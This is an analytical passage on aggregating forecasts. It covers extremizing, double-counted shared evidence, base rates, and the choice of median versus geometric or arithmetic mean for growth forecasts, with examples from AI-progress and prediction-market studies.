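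Results in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system built from language models, help separate the effect of random error on an average forecast from the effect of forecasters knowing different things. On one set of questions, the median forecast of about 49 members of the public had a Brier score of 0.1450 (lower is better), while their mean forecast scored 0.1586. For superforecasters, with about eight answers per question, the median scored 0.1110 and the mean 0.1123. Random error therefore seems to distort the average of ordinary people much more than that of skilled forecasters. Skilled forecasters would probably gain from extremizing (moving their average closer to 0% or 100%) mainly because they know different things.

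Extremizing has worked well in several tests. Satopää et al. (2014) cite a study by Mellers and colleagues in which it improved averaged forecasts of international events. The AIA system averages ten runs per question. On 498 questions, averaging improved the Brier score from 0.1182 for a single run to 0.1140, and extremizing the average with the factor √3 produced a larger improvement, to 0.1076. Most of the gain from extremizing came from forecasts of 20 to 40 or 60 to 80 per cent, since a forecast already at 99 per cent has little room to improve. But ten runs of one system lack the private evidence that ten people might each have, so part of the gain may have come from correcting a system whose individual runs were too cautious.

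The same correction has since failed on other forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied it to a forecaster based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, using questions published between May and July 2026, and the Brier score worsened by 1.7 per cent. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), the best-fitting factor for one set of questions was 0.56, which moves forecasts toward the middle instead of away from it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a model that was overconfident on questions from the betting site Polymarket but underconfident on questions from a database of economic statistics. The best factor therefore depends on the forecaster and the subject. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* also raises the worry that choosing the factor gives the analyst one more number to adjust.

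### Shared evidence and the base rate

Lichtendahl and colleagues work out when extremizing is justified. Each forecast includes the background information that every forecaster starts from. Averaging two forecasts counts that information twice, but the combined forecast should count it only once.

Two analysts could use the simplest model to estimate the chance that the next power plant of a new design will open on time. They start by treating every success rate as equally likely. After s of n plants have opened on time, the model gives the next one a probability of (1 + s)/(2 + n). Each analyst has seen two plants, both of which opened on time, so each estimates 75 per cent. The pooled evidence gives 5/6, or 83 per cent, if they saw four different plants between them, but still 75 per cent if they saw the same two.

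Shared evidence can even make the average too extreme. Suppose two analysts have each watched two plants, including one that both watched. One analyst saw two successes and says 75 per cent, and the other saw a success and a failure and says 50. The shared plant must have succeeded, so the full record is two successes in three plants, which gives 60 per cent. The average is 62.5 per cent because it counts the shared success twice.

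Most extremizing methods push probabilities away from 50 per cent, but Satopää and Ungar argue that they should push away from the base rate, which is how often such events happen in general. In a place where it rains on 20 per cent of days, an average forecast of 30 per cent means rain is more likely than usual, so extremizing should raise it.

This matters especially for fast-growing technologies, because a take-off usually has a low base rate. Suppose that 5 per cent of new products reach half of all households within ten years, and a panel gives one product a 20 per cent chance, evidently because its members have found something promising about it. Extremizing away from the base rate with a factor of √3 raises the forecast to 44 per cent. The usual method, extremizing away from 50 per cent, cuts the original forecast to 8 per cent with the same factor, so a forecast that was already too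 moderate about an unlikely success becomes more pessimistic.

### Three averages of the same growth forecasts

Pooling works the same way for growth rates. In the previous section's example, normal growth was 0.10 a year in logarithms, and one person had evidence pointing to 0.50 and forecast 0.30. If five people each have such evidence, independent of the others', each will forecast 0.30. Someone with all five pieces would give the evidence a weight of 5/6 and forecast 0.43, or 54 per cent a year. Over ten years, that is 76-fold growth instead of the 20-fold growth implied by 0.30.

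When panel members disagree, the choice of average also affects the combined forecast. Suppose five people expect a quantity to grow by yearly factors of 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 2 and 3. Over five years, those factors compound to 2.5, 3.7, 7.6, 32 and 243. The table combines these forecasts in five ways. The last column shows k for someone who compares each result with a trend of yearly doubling and uses no growth as the reference rate.

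| Way of combining | Multiple after 5 years | k |
|---|---|---|
| Average the doubling times | 5.9 | 0.51 |
| Median | 7.6 | 0.59 |
| Geometric mean of the multiples | 14 | 0.76 |
| Average the yearly factors | 19 | 0.85 |
| Arithmetic mean of the multiples | 58 | 1.17 |

The same five opinions can therefore produce a severely shrunken forecast or one of faster growth than the trend, depending on how they are combined. The gap between the combined forecasts widens with time, and after ten years the median is 58, the geometric mean 197 and the arithmetic mean about 12,000.

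The arithmetic mean is the expected quantity if each of the five forecasts is equally likely to be right, so it suits someone whose costs rise in proportion to the quantity, such as an operator estimating how much electricity to buy. But the highest forecast makes up 84 per cent of the mean after five years and 98 per cent after ten, so a typing error in that one forecast could decide the result. The geometric mean averages the logarithms and treats a forecast of double the right figure as no worse than a forecast of half. It is the natural choice for comparing growth rates. The median ignores how far each forecast is from the middle, which limits the influence of frivolous forecasts but also that of the one forecaster who may have understood the trend.

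Readers who are given only "the panel's forecast" don't get to make this decision, and usually aren't told that it was made. Most of the AI forecasts in earlier sections are medians, which are a sensible default when some survey answers are careless but a poor guide for anyone who would suffer most from very fast growth.

### When opinion splits into two camps

The median is least informative when a panel splits into two groups, for example when some members expect a yearly growth factor of 1.3 and the others expect yearly tripling.

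| Share expecting tripling | Median after 5 years | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7 | 5.6 | 28 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 20 | 99 |
| 60% | 243 | 46 | 147 |

The median stays at 3.7 as the fast camp grows from 10 to 40 per cent of the panel, then jumps to 243 when a few more members join that camp. The members change their minds steadily, but anyone following the median would conclude that the panel had ignored the news for years and then overreacted. The geometric mean moves more smoothly, but with 40 per cent in the fast camp it is 20, a forecast nobody on the panel believes.

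The remedy is to publish the spread of individual forecasts. On the Millennium Prize question, for example, the median LEAP expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a solution by 2030, but a quarter of the experts gave at least a 50 per cent chance. A reader who needed to prepare for an early solution would have learned more from the second figure.

### A slow consensus of jumpy forecasters

Economists have found a similar contrast between groups and their members. Coibion and Gorodnichenko regressed forecast errors on forecast revisions, where a positive coefficient means that forecasters revised in the right direction but not far enough. For the average inflation forecast of American professionals, the coefficient was about 1.2, so when the average forecast rose by one point, inflation tended to come out about 1.2 points above the new forecast. For individual forecasters, Bordalo and colleagues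 mostly found negative coefficients, a sign of overreaction.

Both findings can be true of the same people. Go back to the case in which normal growth is 0.10 and private evidence deserves a weight of one half. Suppose the true rate is now 0.50, and that the members of a large panel each have evidence scattered around it. They overreact and give their evidence a weight of 0.7. Someone whose evidence points to 0.70 should forecast 0.40 but says 0.52. Across the panel, the random errors cancel and the average piece of evidence is 0.50, so the average forecast is

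0.10 + 0.7 × (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.38

That is still well short of 0.50. Each member trusted noisy evidence too much, but the panel's average evidence had almost no noise and deserved nearly full weight.

In general, if w is the correct weight on private evidence and v is the weight that people actually use, the test gives

individual coefficient = w/v − 1

average forecast's coefficient = (1 − v)/v

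With w = 0.5 and v = 0.7, the values are −0.29 for individuals and +0.43 for the average forecast. Whenever v is between w and 1, individuals overreact and their average underreacts. The average would also respond more slowly if members updated at different times.

This explanation applies only when forecasters have private evidence. When METR publishes a new time horizon estimate, everyone on a panel forecasting AI sees the same number, so averaging their forecasts doesn't cancel the error in it. If the panel's average forecast changes too little after a public result, its members must have adjusted their own forecasts too little.

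### A million forecasts

Large forecasting platforms have been better calibrated than one might expect from the theorem on averages. In *The knowability of the future*, Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues examined about a million forecasts from the markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold and the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions covered twelve subjects and horizons from hours to years. Overall, events given a 70 per cent probability happened about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The economist Alex Tabarrok wrote "Can't beat that" in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026).

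The theorem does not apply to market prices because they are not averages of private opinions. Someone with evidence that the price is too low can keep buying, which pushes the price up until it reflects that evidence. Participants can also see the current price or group forecast and build on it, unlike people who answer a survey separately.

According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the platforms systematically overestimated the probability of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated that of election events. Calibration was already visible after the first quarter of a contract's life. Forecasts then became more accurate mainly because participants got better at telling which events would happen.

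The error on technology counts against the view that crowds generally expect too little of it, but a contract on whether a company will release a product by June differs from a forecast of compound growth. Excessive moderation can also look like optimism when most of the events in question are unlikely. If the right probability is 5 per cent and a market shrinks the log-odds by a fifth, its forecast will be 9 per cent. In a category made up of such questions, the market would overestimate on average just by pulling its forecasts toward the middle. The direction of the average error can't distinguish this from real optimism about technology, so a calibration slope for each subject would be more informative.

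Decker (2026) objects in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that calibration alone doesn't make a forecast informative. Good calibration over a million questions shows that the platforms' probabilities were not badly compressed overall, but a bias in a few hundred questions about fast-growing technologies would barely affect that result.

### Low forecasts without a crowd

Averaging cannot explain a low forecast from one person or institution. The IEA's solar projections, OPEC's first forecast for electric cars and Todd's low forecast for FrontierMath are among the clearest cases of forecasts below the trend, and each came from a single source.

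Even for panels, combining by median can explain only so much of a low forecast. The LEAP experts' median for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 31 per cent, when the trend in log-odds pointed to 77. At least half the experts had therefore forecast 31 per cent or less themselves, so much of the caution was already in the individual forecasts. If the experts had held different evidence, pooling it might have justified a higher figure than a typical member gave, but they had all seen much the same scores.

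Extremizing also makes a forecast worse when the crowd is already on the wrong side of 50 per cent. Raising a forecast from 70 to 81 per cent reduces the Brier penalty by 0.05 if the event happens and increases it by 0.17 if it doesn't, so it improves the average score only when such events happen more than about 76 per cent of the time. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Extremizing by the usual factor of √3 lowers this to 0.15 per cent, or about 1 in 660. Both the superforecasters and the experts put all four AI outcomes below 50 per cent. All four happened, so the same correction would have made all eight forecasts worse.
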